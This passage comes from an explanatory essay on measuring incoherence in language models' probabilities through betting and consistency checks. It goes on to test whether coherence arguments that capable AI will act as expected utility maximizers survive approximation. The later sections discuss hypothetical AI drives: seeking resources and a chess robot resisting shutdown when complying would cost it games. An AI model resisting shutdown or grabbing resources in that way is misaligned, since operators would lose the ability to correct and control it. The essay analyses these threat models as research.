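Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. Moving to the nearest coherent credences lowers the total Brier score in every world by at least the squared distance, so incoherence must have added at least 0.0028 to Mistral Small 3.2's average, about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models. Memorization could explain another part, since some of the models have training data from after the test period, and a model that had memorized how the stocks moved would be both accurate and coherent. So the correlation doesn't show that making a given model more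 coherent would make its forecasts much better.

### How the questions change the score

Andrews and Sarkar ran most of their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. In one, they showed it two stocks at once and added 16 questions about both, such as whether each would rise by more than one standard deviation. The extra questions raised the average score by 0.0024.

Adding questions can never lower the score, so they also compared sets of eight questions. Each set asked about the four ranges for one stock and about four combinations of ranges for the two stocks. In a "linked" set, the four combinations together made up one of the first stock's ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In a "dispersed" set, the combinations belonged to different ranges. Linked sets scored 0.001 higher on average, and 0.002 higher when the questions were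 about two days instead of two stocks. Answers given separately have one more equation to violate in a linked set, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the model answered linked questions worse.

The score also depended on the wording of the prompt. It fell when the prompt listed how often past returns had landed in each range, but rose sharply when the prompt told the model to count them itself. Naming the company raised the score a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. Irrelevant remarks, such as the user mentioning a cup of coffee or a phone battery at 70 per cent, also changed the score, and some raised it about tenfold.

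The two remarks with the largest effects were that the user was optimistic about the stock and that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". The optimism might be evidence about the stock, but a coherent forecaster that took it into account would adjust all 14 answers consistently. The gut feeling is a less fair test, because the user repeated it with every question and so in effect gave 70 per cent both to an event and to its complement. A model that gave the remark any weight would take on some of the user's incoherence.

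When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, its incoherence fell to about the size of rounding errors. So the model can answer these questions coherently, but often doesn't when asked them one at a time. Random variation explains little of the difference, because 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Andrews and Sarkar did not try the combined prompt on the other fourteen models.

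### A market maker that moves its prices

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured incoherence by a different kind of betting. The team came mainly from universities, including ETH Zurich and Warwick, and the paper passed peer review for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. Instead of limiting the bettor's stakes, they let the prices move. The model plays the part of a market maker that raises its price as the bettor buys and lowers it as the bettor sells. If the bettor moves the price of a proposition from c to p, the bettor's gain is

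- ln p − ln c if the proposition is true, and
- ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − c) if it is false.

Suppose the model starts with prices of 0.6 for A and 0.6 for not-A, and the bettor moves both to 0.5. If A is true, the bettor loses 0.182 on A and gains 0.223 on not-A, for a profit of 0.041. If A is false, the amounts swap and the profit is the same. No other prices guarantee a larger profit. Even with no limit on stakes, the profit is finite because each purchase costs more than the last.

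The KL divergence of these credences from coherence is also 0.041. The bettor's profit is how much the logarithmic score improves when the new prices replace the old ones, and the KL divergence is the largest improvement that anyone can guarantee. Paleka and colleagues' measure therefore has the KL divergence's properties, so its values can't be compared with Andrews and Sarkar's.

| Credences | L∞ distance | Logarithmic market measure |
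|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in A, 0.51 in not-A | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 in A, 0.6 in not-A | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 in A, 0.6 in not-A | 0.1 | 0.041 |
| 0.89 in A, 0.01 in not-A | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| The three stock forecasts | 0.011 | 0.0009 |

For credences near the middle of the scale, an error ten times as large makes the market measure about a hundred times as large. Errors near 0 and 1 add more to the market measure, so by that measure the agent with credences of 0.89 and 0.01 is more incoherent than the one with 0.6 and 0.6, but by L∞ distance it is less incoherent. Converting one measure into the other therefore requires knowing the credences.

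Paleka and colleagues collected questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. They had a language model write logically related questions, such as the negation of a question or the conjunction of two. They put each question separately to eight models, most with more than one style of prompt, and ran ten kinds of check on the answers. The table shows how closely each check's score correlated with the Brier score across these forecasters, and how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each check. A failure is a market measure of at least 0.01, which is about what a forecaster gets by giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation.

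| What the check requires | Correlation with Brier score (sites, news) | o1-mini failures (sites, news) |
|---|---|---|
| P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60, −0.36 | 58%, 52% |
| Two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57, 0.13 | 56%, 53% |
| If P entails Q, P is no more probable than Q | 0.51, 0.21 | 27%, 18% |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20, 0.02 | 65%, 57% |
| "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68, 0.54 | 24%, 23% |
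| "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14, −0.24 | 48%, 48% |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20, 0.63 | 60%, 63% |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92, 0.71 | 41%, 66% |
| The same product rule holds for three events | 0.78, 0.75 | 30%, 54% |
| P equals the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q" | 0.20, −0.11 | 47%, 45% |

The failure rates come from 2024 models and are weak evidence about current ones. The correlations are of more lasting interest because they bear on whether researchers can use incoherence to judge forecasts before the outcomes are known. The two checks based on the product rule correlated most strongly with the forecasters' Brier scores. Across all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 for questions from the sites and 0.49 for questions from the news. But the same forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test,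 also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 respectively. Incoherence was only a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than general ability was. Because there were few forecasters and ten checks, some of the highest correlations may also be due to chance.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by replacing each one with the price the bettor would move it to. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but they were not reliably better on other checks or more accurate. This is consistent with the theorem that moving to the nearest coherent credences improves accuracy in every world. The theorem is about the total score for all the related questions, whereas this method keeps only the corrected answer to the original question. If A is true, lowering the credences in A and not-A from 0.6 to 0.5 makes the forecast of A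 worse and improves only the forecast of not-A.

### What incoherence can prove about calibration

A predictor is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this normally requires knowing which events happened. In an October 2026 preprint, Takahiro Kato of NP-hard, Inc. asks how much one can prove about calibration from incoherence alone.

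Coherent answers can be unrelated to what happens, so coherence does not prove calibration. An incoherent predictor can also be calibrated. Kato's example is the predictor described earlier, which gives A a probability of 0 or 1 but always gives not-A a probability of 0.5.

Between these extremes, incoherence can prove that calibration is at least somewhat bad. Suppose a predictor gives these four pairs of answers equally often:

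| Probability of A | Probability of not-A | Distance from coherence, averaged over the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The average distance is 3/16, but the average calibration error can be as low as 1/16. Suppose A is true exactly when the predictor gives it a probability of 1. Then all its answers about A are calibrated, and so is its answer of 0.5 for not-A, since not-A is true in half of the cases where it gives that answer. Only the answers of 0.75 and 0.25 are off, each by 0.25, and they make up a quarter of all the answers, which gives an average error of 1/16. Kato proves that no other pattern of outcomes gives a smaller error, so 1/16 is the most calibration error that anyone can prove without seeing the outcomes. Reporting the average distance as the calibration error would overstate this provable amount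 by a factor of three.

This lower bound can change abruptly. If the predictor in the counterexample gave not-A a probability of 0.499 whenever it gave A a probability of 0, and 0.501 whenever it gave A a probability of 1, the provable error would jump from 0 to just over 0.25, because the bettor could work out from the price of not-A which case had come up. Rounding the answers to two decimal places would bring the bound back to 0. Kato therefore limits how quickly the bettor's stakes may change with the price. The resulting bound is lower but changes smoothly, and is still positive whenever the original bound is.

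Kato tested the method on four predictors that sort texts into categories. Each predictor chose among all the categories and also answered separate questions, such as whether a news story was about sport and whether it was not. A "certificate" is a lower bound on the average calibration error that allows for the limited number of texts. Kato fixed the procedure in advance, and all seven certificates were positive at a joint confidence level of 95 per cent.

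| Predictor | News stories, 4 categories | Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial decision model | 0.029 | not collected after a pilot |
| Eikos-4B, an open-weight decision model | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the language model behind Eikos | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| A DeBERTa text classifier | 0.070 | 0.032 |

Qwen3.5-4B's probabilities for encyclopedia entries are thus off by at least 0.194 on average, whatever the right categories are. This assumes that the texts are independent draws from the same source and that every text belongs to one of the listed categories. When Kato did use the correct labels to estimate the errors, the certificates were between about half and nine tenths of the estimates.

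The certificates don't rank the predictors by accuracy, because a predictor with a low certificate may have a large error that leaves its answers coherent. They also don't show which answer is wrong. If a predictor's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1.19 on average, the error could be entirely in either one. A much simpler bettor did almost as well as Kato's full method, even though it used the same stakes for every text and so could detect only incoherence in the average answers. An auditor could therefore have found most of the provable error in these predictors by checking whether their average answers were coherent.

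### Training against a bettor

In a September 2026 preprint that has had no outside peer review, Daniel Dragonevskiy, who gives no affiliation, tested four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy asked them about the same propositions as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. The probabilities come from how likely the model was to begin its answer with a word such as "yes", not from numbers the model wrote out.

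Within one format, the median guaranteed loss was at most 0.024, below the 0.05 that Dragonevskiy had set in advance as the minimum for the project to be worthwhile. A bettor who could buy in one format and sell in the other did better, with average profits of 0.15 per unit of total stake against the smallest model and 0.064 against the largest. Dragonevskiy found this only by looking through the results afterwards. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median losses were 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths, where the most a bettor can win from two prices is 0.5.

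Such large losses can also come from measurement errors. In an early run, one of the answer options was a Russian letter that also begins the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. Dragonevskiy noticed the error because the bettor's profits across formats were implausibly high, and discarded the run.

To reduce such losses, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions with a penalty equal to the most a bettor could win by betting on a statement and its negation, or on two formats of one statement. The median loss on statements and their negations was 0.003, compared with 0.33 for models trained on the facts alone. But two of the four runs collapsed, and the models could no longer answer simple questions about chains of comparisons better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, and a bettor can't profit from either. In one, the model gave every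 proposition a credence of 0.5. In the other, its credences were extreme and agreed with one another but were unrelated to the truth.

The remedy was a further penalty, the squared error on propositions whose truth was known. In ten new runs, the median loss on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 without either penalty, and the average loss across formats was 0.041, compared with 0.12. The models answered 85 per cent of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83 per cent for models trained only on the facts. Eight of the ten runs passed Dragonevskiy's test for stability.

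The accuracy penalty alone reduced the loss on negations to 0.12 but didn't reduce the loss across formats. The bettor therefore produced all of the improvement across formats, but only part of the improvement on negations.

The results were less reliable on a larger model. With the same settings, one of four runs on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed and another narrowly failed the stability test. Four runs with adjusted settings all succeeded, which is encouraging, but four runs are too few to be conclusive. All the tests used propositions built from templates, so it isn't known whether the training would help with ordinary text.

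### Whose credences are these?

A Dutch book shows incoherence only if the same agent holds all the credences, which may not be true of answers from separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a preprint by three Oxford researchers, used thirty sets of forecasting questions to compare asking in separate conversations with asking in one. When the researchers asked the questions separately, they could make a Dutch book in more than half of the sets for almost every model and type of violation. When they asked them in one conversation, this fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for Gemma 4 31B. They suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one conversation to the next.

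Coherence within one conversation is also weak evidence of such beliefs. A model that has just given A a probability of 0.6 can subtract from 1 to get 0.4 for not-A. If the questions had come in the opposite order, it might have started with 0.6 for not-A and ended with 0.4 for A. Both conversations would be coherent, though the probability of A would differ between them.

Training on human text can make a model's answers change with the context. In an example based on one of Dragonevskiy's theorems, two authors write equal amounts, and one asserts a claim that the other denies. The author who asserts it writes in a formal style 60 per cent of the time, and the other does so 40 per cent of the time. A model that predicts their text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal context and 0.4 in an informal one. These are correct predictions about the authors, because the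 style is evidence about who is writing. But the style a user chooses for a question is not evidence about the claim. A bettor can buy at 0.4 in an informal context, sell at 0.6 in a formal one, and make a profit of 0.1 per unit of total stake.

Conflicting probabilities can harm people who combine a model's answers, whether or not the model has beliefs. Kato describes software that sends a customer's message to the billing department if the probability that it asks for a refund exceeds a threshold, and to general support if the probability that it asks for something else does. If both probabilities are 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the message goes to both departments. When the concern is how such software behaves, the agent is the whole system, and separate sessions are the right way to test it. Someone testing whether a model can reason coherently should ask the questions together.

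A low score can mislead under either method. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of a single outcome is perfectly coherent, however absurd the outcome. Their 14 questions would detect incoherence in a model that always answers 0.5, but not in one that always gives probability 1 to the stock soaring. Many simpler tests would catch neither model. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 0.5 every time passes three of their ten checks.

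Dragonevskiy found signs of this dogmatism in Qwen2.5-7B, whose median loss within one format was only 0.0001. The model was nearly certain of most of its answers, including those about fictional people and objects. Another of the four models, SmolLM3-3B, was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones, as one would expect if its confidence tracked its knowledge. Its median loss was worse, at 0.019, despite this more sensible pattern of confidence.

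## Do arguments that capable AI agents will be coherent survive approximation?

Language models still give incoherent probabilities, but according to an influential argument, AI systems will become coherent as they become more capable. In an early version of this argument, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) concluded that self-improving systems will represent their goals as utility functions and try to "approximate rational economic behavior". A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. An agent maximizes expected utility if it always chooses the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by its credences.

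The prediction matters because of what such agents might do. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a system maximizing expected utility will usually seek more physical and computational resources, whatever its goal, because most goals require them. Omohundro also expects a robot whose only goal is to win at chess to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

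### The argument

Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reason roughly as follows:

1. If an agent doesn't maximize expected utility, some series of bets or trades will cost it something it values and give it nothing in return.
2. Competitors profit by finding such weaknesses, and an agent that can alter itself benefits from removing them first.
3. Sufficiently capable agents will therefore have no such weaknesses that matter.
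4. So sufficiently capable agents will behave like expected utility maximizers.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles and wastes energy even if nobody else profits. He adds that markets and natural selection act only on weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, while a self-improving AI would consider every possible weakness and have an incentive to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

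*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) also shows how incoherence can cause losses without an opponent. A hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he pays $600,000 to save a life in one department and refuses to pay $500,000 to save a life in another, he could save more lives by moving money from the first to the second. Apart from complications with very large programmes, he avoids this waste only if his choices fit a single price per life.

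In another of Yudkowsky's examples, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether such a person gets nothing or gets the option selected by a switch, which starts on the certain million. Before the toss, the switch gives the person a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, so the person pays a cent to move it to the riskier option, which gives a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. If the person wins the toss, the choice is between a certain million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so the person pays another cent to move the switch back. The person ends up one or two cents worse off, depending on the coin, than if they had left the switch alone.

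Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if humans can't see a powerful AI making self-defeating choices, it will look coherent to them, at least approximately. The argument therefore allows for approximation, but it includes no measure of how close the approximation must be.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that maximizing some utility function does not constrain behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a cent to swap an apple for a banana at noon, another to swap the banana for a carrot at one o'clock, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple at two o'clock. Every swap in what looks like a money pump is an improvement under a utility function that ranks a banana above an apple at noon, a carrot above a banana at one o'clock, and an apple above a carrot at two o'clock.

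AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any behaviour can be treated as maximizing utility, because an agent could always have a utility function that ranks its actual history above every other. Even a robot that twitches at random maximizes such a function, though nobody would say that it pursues a goal.

The objection also affects measures of incoherence. The fruit trader has lost three cents if an apple is worth the same to it at any time, and nothing if the time matters. Afriat's index avoids the problem by assuming that utility depends only on the quantities bought and that more is better. Without an assumption of this kind, every agent's loss is zero. The assumption has to come from knowledge of what the agent cares about, because the trades fit either description.

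*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* says Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, though a force towards goals is weaker than a guarantee of reaching them. AI Impacts notes that this force acts only on agents whose choices can frustrate their own preferences.

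Another reply appeals to simplicity. An agent that responded to its history without any pattern would need a separate instruction for every possible history. After 300 yes-or-no observations, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any agent that someone could build must therefore follow simpler rules. But an agent that moves at random also follows a simple rule, so simplicity alone doesn't show that an agent will have goals.

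The most convincing reply to Shah's objection is that developers reward AI systems for results, such as programs that pass their tests, and this favours systems that act to bring about results. The objection then matters much less in practice, but our reason to expect AI systems to have goals comes from how they are trained, not from the coherence theorems.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

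*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) argues against the claim that an agent must either maximize expected utility or be open to losses. AI safety writers often attribute this claim to a family of theorems, but Thornley finds that none of the theorems they cite establishes it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences can be represented by expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Their theorem isn't about losses, unlike Dutch book theorems, which constrain only credences. Yudkowsky considers Abraham Wald's complete class theorem the real argument for coherence. It concerns policies that no other policy beats, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

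Thornley concentrates on completeness, the requirement that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

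A gap can lead to a loss. Suppose the agent would still have no preference between the egg and the album if $500 were added to the egg. It might then trade the egg and $500 for the album, and later trade the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it ends up $500 poorer.

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that had given up the egg plus $500 would then refuse the egg alone. Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

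The policy also requires a memory of past offers, so a language model that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next couldn't follow it across conversations. Thornley says that when an agent loses because it doesn't know what trades are coming, its preferences aren't necessarily at fault. That is a fair point about rationality, but an agent that forgets past offers may still lose the $500.

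In the discussion of Thornley's essay, a critic offers a small theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a highest price it will pay for each possible swap between outcomes, and no cycle of swaps has a positive total price. Then if the agent would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it would have to be paid to move from C back to A. Thornley accepts the theorem but replies that it rules out only cycles, not every failure to maximize expected utility. The critic acknowledges that the theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every swap.

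This theorem has an approximate version for any finite list of outcomes. Suppose no cycle of swaps costs the agent more than ε per swap on average. Then there is a utility function, measured in money, such that the agent never pays more for a swap than the gain in utility plus ε. Subtracting ε from every price leaves no cycle with a positive total. The utility of each outcome can then be defined as the most the agent would pay in total, at these reduced prices, along any route of swaps that ends there, counting no swaps as zero.

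However, the result limits only overpayment. An agent that demands a million dollars before making any swap is safe from money pumps, but it will keep whatever it started with. A low rate of loss can therefore come from caution as well as from coherence, and Thornley's objection applies to approximate versions of the argument too.

Continuity causes a different problem, because nobody has found a money pump that exploits violations of it. The closest case is an agent that will pay a cent to avoid any chance, however small, of some disaster. That may be a poor bargain, but the agent doesn't suffer a sure loss.

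### Who would collect a small loss?

In a few settings, quantitative theorems support the claim that incoherence permits losses. An agent's guaranteed loss is at most its L∞ distance from coherence times the total stakes, and a comparable result holds for Afriat's index on finite lists of purchases. The result about swaps requires known prices. But no theorem implies that capable agents will remove the weaknesses these results measure. *AI prediction case study 5* makes this criticism of Omohundro and adds that real agents can be only approximately rational.

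Transaction fees and the cost of finding the right bets discourage people from exploiting a slightly incoherent agent. Suppose an agent is within 0.001 of coherence, so a bettor can win at most 0.1 cents per dollar staked. If the bettor spends $10,000 to find the right bets and pays 0.02 cents per dollar in fees, they must stake at least $12.5 million to break even.

The calculation changes if millions of copies of a model are in use. A bettor who finds an inconsistency in one copy can try to exploit it in all of them, which spreads the effort of the search over many bets. The copies can't share information about the bettor unless somebody connects them. And since a model often repeats its answers exactly, as in Andrews and Sarkar's tests, at least some inconsistencies will still be there when the bettor returns.

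But even a determined opponent may not need a money pump. Fraudsters supply false information, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. Both methods also work against perfectly coherent agents. Developers who want to protect an AI system from exploitation might do better to improve its knowledge of finance than to remove its remaining inconsistencies.

Company boards suggest that competition can leave this kind of weakness in place. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Yet many companies in competitive industries let their boards decide by majority vote, presumably because outsiders can rarely exploit such cycles or because voting has other advantages.

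An agent may also have a reason not to correct its own incoherence. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it could design a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would be safe from this money pump, but it would sometimes pay to exchange C for A, even though its designer prefers C.

### How hard does training push?

Most of an AI system's decisions involve no one who is trying to exploit it. In those decisions, the loss from incoherence shrinks much faster than the incoherence itself. An agent offered bets at random prices has an avoidable loss of half its squared distance from coherence, so making that distance ten times smaller makes the loss a hundred times smaller.

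Suppose an agent can buy a one-unit bet on A and another on not-A, each at a random price between 0 and 1. The table compares three such agents with a coherent agent that has credence 0.5 in each and faces the same prices and outcomes. The last column shows about how many pairs of bets it takes for the average difference in their results to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

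| Credences in A and not-A | Sure loss to a bettor, with stakes of at most 1 | Avoidable loss at random prices | Pairs of bets needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1,800 |
| 0.51, 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 2 million |
| 0.501, 0.501 | 0.002 | 0.000001 | 2 billion |

Each tenfold reduction in incoherence makes what remains about a thousand times harder to detect from results alone. Training algorithms adjust to differences smaller than two standard errors, but they learn from the same noisy results. Training for good results should therefore remove large inconsistencies much sooner than small ones, and may never remove the smallest.

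A trainer who checks for consistency directly can avoid this problem. Two answers of 0.51 add up to 1.02, and the trainer can see this immediately without knowing whether A is true. So the pressure towards coherence depends heavily on whether anyone tests for it and whether the trainer knows which answers should fit together.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training also reduces incoherence. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding models for accurate forecasts reduced their violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although the training didn't target consistency. Andrews also cites Kim and colleagues, who in 2026 reduced inconsistency between models' current and later predictions by penalizing it directly. These studies support the prediction that training will reduce incoherence, but they don't show that the remaining incoherence will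 be negligible.

### A small loss does not imply similar behaviour

Even if capable agents lose very little through incoherence, they need not behave almost like expected utility maximizers, as Robert's budget shows.

Suppose every programme Robert funds costs at most $600,000 per life saved, every programme he rejects costs at least $500,000 per life saved, and he spends his whole budget. Moving $3 million from funded programmes to rejected ones would then lose at least five lives and save at most six. Any better plan differs from his by moving money in this way, so Robert already saves at least five sixths of the lives the best plan would save.

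But his decisions may differ completely from the best plan. Robert might spend $60 million on programmes that cost $600,000 per life and save 100 people, while rejecting programmes that would have saved 120 for the same money. He and an ideal administrator would then disagree about every programme. If the programmes he chose cost $500,001 per life and the ones he rejected cost $500,000, he would waste almost nothing, but he and the ideal administrator could still disagree about every programme.

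The same is true of the behaviour that worries Omohundro. Suppose the operators of a chess robot switch it off for one hour in every thousand. If it always complies, it loses about 0.1 per cent of its games. A robot that comes within 0.1 per cent of the best possible result could therefore resist every shutdown or comply with them all. But if the operators plan to switch it off for good on its first day, it would lose nearly all its games by complying, and a near-maximizer that cared only about winning would resist if it could. How much we can infer about shutdown from an approximate argument therefore depends on how much the agent would lose by complying.

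The arguments can survive approximation somewhat better for credences. An agent whose credences are all within ε of some coherent assignment chooses differently from an agent with that assignment only when the price of a bet falls between their credences. If prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that happens in at most a fraction ε of decisions. But with ε at 0.001, the probability that the two agents differ at least once in a thousand independent decisions can be as high as 63 per cent, and one different choice can lead to different situations later.

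So the argument survives approximation only in a weaker form. Developers and competitors have reason to make AI systems more coherent, especially where mistakes are frequent, serious and easy to exploit. This is some reason to expect smaller losses, but we can't infer from small losses alone that a system will seek resources or resist shutdown.

### Rare decisions with high stakes

An average rate of incoherence can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions. In 9,999 of them, the stake is 1 and the agent is within 0.001 of coherence. In the remaining one, the stake is a million and the agent is 0.3 away from coherence.

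The average distance is 0.00103, barely more than in the ordinary decisions. An auditor who examined 1,000 decisions at random would have a 90% chance of missing the exceptional one. Yet a bettor present for all the decisions could win about 10 from the ordinary ones and 300,000 from the exceptional one. Weighting each distance by its stake gives a rate of about 0.3.

A measure based on the worst Dutch book instead of an average can also miss incoherence in rare cases, because learning that an unlikely event has happened can turn a tiny incoherence into a large one. For example, an agent's credences about an emergency could be almost coherent today, but once the emergency happens, the agent could become certain both that a valve is open and that it is closed. To detect this in advance, a tester would have to ask the agent what it would believe in an emergency.

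Training and competition are also least likely to help in such cases, because there are so few examples. The self-examining AI that Omohundro describes would do better. In the 10,000-decision example, the exceptional case exposes the agent to an average loss of 30 per decision, compared with 0.001 from the ordinary cases, so an agent that knew about both would correct the exceptional one first. But it would have to recognize the weakness beforehand, and checking every possible emergency may take too much computation even for a very capable agent.

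### Are more capable models more coherent?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the study that bears most directly on preferences. It tests whether a single consistent utility function can account for each language model's stated preferences across diverse scenarios. It also tests whether these utilities have the expected utility property, which holds when the value a model places on a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues report that models' values appear to become more coherent as the models become more capable, and conclude that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer more autonomous systems.

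Part of such a trend could come from models answering more reliably. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking of outcomes, but each answer it gives about a pair of them has a probability q of being the wrong way round. Its answers about three outcomes form a cycle if only the comparison of the best with the worst is wrong, or if only that comparison is right. The probability of a cycle is therefore

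q(1 − q)² + q²(1 − q) = q(1 − q).

If the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, cycles fall from 9 per cent of triples to about 1 per cent, though the ranking hasn't changed. This improvement matters to anyone who trades with the model, but it isn't evidence that the model has developed new or stronger values. Researchers can reduce the effect of these errors by asking each question many times and using the most common answer.

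The stress test by Ajayi and colleagues and the gap between utilities and behaviour in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* are also reasons for caution. Consistent rankings of outcomes in a questionnaire are weaker evidence of coherence than consistent choices among actions that require real sacrifices.

Other comparisons also favour newer or stronger models. Andrews reports that Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that later generations of models showed smaller violations of rational choice. Among the forecasters Andrews and Sarkar studied, the more accurate ones also tended to have more coherent credences, though irrelevant remarks could disrupt even the most coherent forecasters.

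The trend can depend on which bets a tester allows. The largest of Dragonevskiy's four models was almost perfectly coherent within one question format, but a bettor trading across formats could still exploit it heavily on some topics.
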